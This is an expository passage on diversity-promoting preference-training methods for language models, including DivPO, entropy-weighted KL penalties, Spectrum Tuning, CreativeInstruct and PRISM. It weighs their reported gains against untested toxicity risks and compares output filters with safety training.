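Preference training can use only the replies included in its data. Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, therefore treats the choice of candidate replies as being as important a design decision as the training algorithm. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, change only how these replies are chosen and keep the DPO loss the same.

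In Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), the model writes many replies to each prompt and a reward model scores them. DivPO then marks the rarest reply among those scoring near the top as preferred and the most common among those scoring near the bottom as rejected, whereas ordinary DPO would pair the highest-scoring reply with the lowest. A threshold, ρ, sets how near the top or bottom a score must be, as a percentage of the range between the highest and lowest scores. Rarity can be measured by a reply's probability under the model, by how unusual its words are, or by using another language model to rate it.

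Here are four invented comments on the football team's defeat:

| Reply | Reward | How common | Ordinary DPO | DivPO, ρ = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis | 1.0 | Common | Preferred | – |
| Joke | 0.8 | Rare | – | Preferred |
| Cliché | −0.7 | Common | – | Rejected |
| Insult | −1.0 | Rare | Rejected | – |

DivPO promotes the joke, which ordinary DPO would not have used. But it doesn't penalise the insult, because the cliché is more common. Favouring rare replies can therefore help bad ones as well as good ones. With other prompts or samples, the insult might be the more common reply, and DivPO would then penalise it.

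In one trial, models generated 10,000 fictional people, each with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. For each field, Lanchantin and colleagues divided the number of distinct entries by the number of valid outputs, then averaged the three shares. The average was 8.5% after DPO on replies that the model generated as it trained, and 54.1% after the same kind of training with DivPO. The original chat model, Llama-3.1-8B, had 24.1%, but fewer than half of its outputs were valid, and a smaller collection contains fewer repeats. The reward in this task checked only the format, so it did not favor real cities over invented ones.

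In another trial, the models listed five words that could appear in a story with a given title. With ρ at 30%, DivPO's lists were 74.6% more diverse than DPO's, and their quality score was 6.4% lower. The paper's abstract calls this an increase in story diversity, which overstates a result measured on lists of five words. When the original Llama model turned the lists into one-paragraph stories, 16 stories from DivPO's lists contained 814 distinct words, only 15% more than the 708 in 16 stories from DPO's lists.

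Good evidence shows that DivPO increases variety in short, structured outputs. In longer text the gain is smaller, and wording varies more than plot does. Lanchantin and colleagues measured diversity and quality but not toxicity, so it is unknown whether DivPO makes text more toxic.

### Splitting the KL penalty

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, change the objective itself. The KL penalty combines two quantities:

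KL(π ‖ π_base) = H(π, π_base) − H(π).

The first, the cross-entropy, is large when the trained model writes replies that the starting model finds improbable. The second, the entropy, is large when the trained model spreads its probability over many replies. Ordinary training gives both the same weight, β. Slocum and colleagues give entropy its own weight, α (unrelated to the α for typicality bias), and maximise

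average reward + α H(π) − β H(π, π_base).

The optimum is then

π*(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x)^(β/α) × exp(r(x,y)/α).

If α equals β, this is the ordinary formula. If α is larger, the result is the same as raising each reply's probability after ordinary training to the power β/α and rescaling. If α is twice β, this means taking the square root, which brings large and small probabilities closer together.

Raising the sampling temperature also flattens probabilities, but at each token, and a few improbable tokens can make a whole reply incoherent. When asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor, a DPO model at a temperature of 1.4 began one competently but ended it in fragments of computer code. The new method flattens the probabilities of whole replies without changing their order, so incoherent replies remain less likely than coherent ones.

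The flattening also affects hateful replies. Consider the worked example where satire and dialect lose reward too, with β = 0.5 as before, α = 1, and each type treated as a single reply. Satire and dialect recover from 7.2% each to 18.1%, but hateful replies rise from 0.05% to 1.5%, about thirty times as many. An ordinary KL penalty with β = 1.3 gives almost the same shares, so splitting the penalty has no benefit in this example. It would make more difference if the starting model's most likely replies were not the ones annotators preferred.

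Slocum and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, then sampled 16 replies to each of 500 prompts. They paired three measures of diversity with three of quality. In all nine pairings, their method gave a better trade-off between diversity and quality than DPO with a raised temperature. In six, it also beat more careful ways of sampling at high temperatures. Every run used a β of 0.1, so the comparison doesn't show whether the method beats ordinary training with a larger β.

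With α = 1 and a neutral starting model, the method would turn an 80–20 split among annotators into an 80–20 split in replies. In practice, it worked best with an α between 1 and the value that gives ordinary training. One likely reason is that annotators disagree on 37% of comparisons in this dataset, often by mistake, and a model that reproduces every disagreement also reproduces the mistakes.

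Quality eventually fell as diversity rose. One of the quality measures came from a reward model fitted to the same comparisons, which penalise harmful replies as well as unhelpful ones. Some of the decline on that measure could therefore have occurred because harmful text returned. Slocum and colleagues report no separate toxicity score, so this method's effect on safety is unknown too.

### Training on many acceptable answers

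Sorensen and colleagues propose Spectrum Tuning to remedy the loss of steerability. The method trains a base model, with supervised learning, on tasks that have many acceptable answers, instead of on comparisons of better and worse replies. The tasks come from a collection of more than 90, part of which the researchers set aside for testing. The collection includes survey responses, poems in a given form and draws from a random distribution. Each training example describes the task and then lists answers in random order, often all from the same person.

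The model learns to predict each answer from the description and the answers before it. For the first answer it has only the description, so it does best by spreading its probability over all plausible answers in proportion to how likely each one is. For later answers it can adjust to the person or pattern it infers from the earlier ones. Stance-distribution matching also aims for a mix of answers, but requires the developer to choose the mix.

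Sorensen and colleagues compared models trained with Spectrum Tuning to their base models on tasks from sources kept out of training. On multiple-choice questions, the tuned models had a lower loss in 14 of 15 comparisons and tied in the other. Their accuracy was the same in 10, better in 3 and worse in 2. On free text, the tuned models matched the base models in 28 of 33 comparisons. Spectrum Tuning therefore mostly preserves a base model's flexibility, which ordinary instruction tuning had reduced.

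These steerability tests measure prediction but not toxicity, so the method's effect on safety is unknown. Because the method starts from the base model, the resulting model also lacks the training to reduce harm that the ordinary chat version received. If the people in the training data hold hateful opinions, a model that predicts them well will express those opinions, which is useful in a simulated survey but risky in a public chatbot.

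*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) tested several preference-training methods on a Llama chat model, including DARLING, which promotes diversity. DARLING generally produced at least as many meaningfully different replies as GRPO. But all the methods also made answers less uniform on tasks with a well-specified objective, where uniformity is desirable.

### Bringing back the base model

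Another approach is to let the base model write part of each reply. *CreativeInstruct* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, August 2026) describes a way to train one model to imitate such a collaboration.

The researchers first generated stories and other texts with a base model and its chat version. The base model chose the next word when many were plausible, and the chat model supplied punctuation and words where the choice was fairly clear. The researchers then put special markers around the stretches that came from the base model and trained the chat model on 12,000 of these texts. When the trained model writes alone, it inserts the markers itself, which switches it into something like the base model's style.

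On story prompts, the Vendi score of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 2.9 to 4.7. The share of distinct names in its stories, measured prompt by prompt, rose from 18% to 37%. Automatic ratings of quality were mixed. The stories' score from a model trained on writers' preferences rose from 5.9 to 6.7 out of 10, but a language model's rating of their relevance to the prompt fell from 4.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Of the two largest models in the trial, each with 32 billion parameters, one scored worse on all four quality measures, and the other scored worse on two and better on two.

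Three annotators, all students with technical backgrounds, compared sets of five stories from the Llama model before and after this training. They judged the set written after training more creative in 70.3% of comparisons and more diverse in 57.4%, which is not significantly different from an even split. Sahu and colleagues left out the judgements of quality because the annotators agreed so poorly on them. This small comparison therefore supports the claim about creativity better than the claim about diversity.

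Sahu and colleagues did not test for toxicity, though there is a specific reason to test their method for it. The method would leave open choices, such as what a character says next, to the base model. Gehman and colleagues found that base models wrote abuse after harmless-looking beginnings, including an opening quotation mark. The chat model wrote the rest of each training text, which may have kept the stories civil, but scores for creativity and names don't measure that.

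In *Shared Nature, Unique Nurture*, Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) leave the model's weights unchanged, partly because changing them risks undoing safety training. Their system, PRISM, picks three random nouns, searches the web for them, and has a model connect the results to the user's question before answering. On a test that counts distinct answers, GPT-4o mini's score rose from 2.65 to 3.41. The answers could still become less safe, because the system removes duplicate, commercial and uninformative web pages, but Tu and colleagues describe no step that removes hateful ones.

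None of these trials of variety reports that harmful content returned, but this is weak evidence of safety because most of them measured only diversity, quality and prediction. The exception is verbalized sampling, which asks a model for several replies with their probabilities, and whose developers also evaluated safety. For the other methods, researchers could easily take the measurements proposed earlier for harm-reduction training, using prompts that border on harmful, before and after applying each method.

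### A varied model with a separate filter

A developer could also have a separate classifier check each reply before the user sees it, so that the model itself doesn't have to be both varied and safe. If the classifier rejected a reply, the model would generate another.

A perfect filter of this kind produces exactly the filtered model from the earlier analysis, in which hateful replies are gone and all others keep their relative odds. Even a biased filter may do less damage than biased training. The table shows the results of applying two filters to the starting model from the worked example. Both miss 5% of hateful replies, and the biased one also rejects 30% of satire and 40% of dialect. The last column repeats the results for the model whose training penalised satire and dialect by 1 point each.

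| Reply type | No filter | Unbiased filter | Biased filter | Biased training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 10% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0.05% |
| Sharp satire | 25% | 27.6% | 24.0% | 7.2% |
| Dialect | 25% | 27.6% | 20.5% | 7.2% |
| Polite standard English | 40% | 44.2% | 54.8% | 85.5% |

The numbers are invented, but training does amplify small differences in score, while a filter with a fixed threshold ignores all differences below it. A filter's mistakes are also easier to find, because a developer can keep the rejected replies and count how many were in dialect. A model trained to avoid dialect leaves no such record. A company can also set different thresholds for a children's app and a tool for novelists without training a second model.

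The main objection is that the filter learns from the same kind of labels as the reward model. If annotators mistake African American English for rudeness, the filter will reject it, and a threshold does not protect text that always scores above it. In the study by Chance and colleagues, for example, a filter that rejected everything Perspective scored at 0.40 or higher would have blocked every post containing the n-word, including the reclaimed uses. Using similar labels also makes the filter a weaker safeguard, because it will probably miss the same politely worded bigotry that the reward model misses.

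How a filter selects replies also matters. Xu and colleagues kept the least toxic of ten continuations. With this method, even a small difference in score can decide which continuation is kept, so it has much of the same problem as training.

Filters have practical limits too. In the table, the filtered model still writes more than ten times as much hateful text as the trained one. To match the trained model, the filter would have to miss fewer than one hateful reply in 200. Anyone who downloads an open model can also run it without the filter. A filter can only reject what the model writes. If the model writes only tirades for the councillor's speech, the playwright will wait while the filter rejects several drafts and then get nothing, whereas safe completions would have trained the model to write the scene.

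A developer could combine training and filtering by training the model only against text that almost everyone would call abuse, and leaving reclaimed slurs and crude satire to a filter that can be set differently for each product. The model would then rarely write the worst text, so the filter wouldn't have to be nearly perfect. Disputed labels would affect only what a particular product shows, and the model would still be able to write the disputed text.
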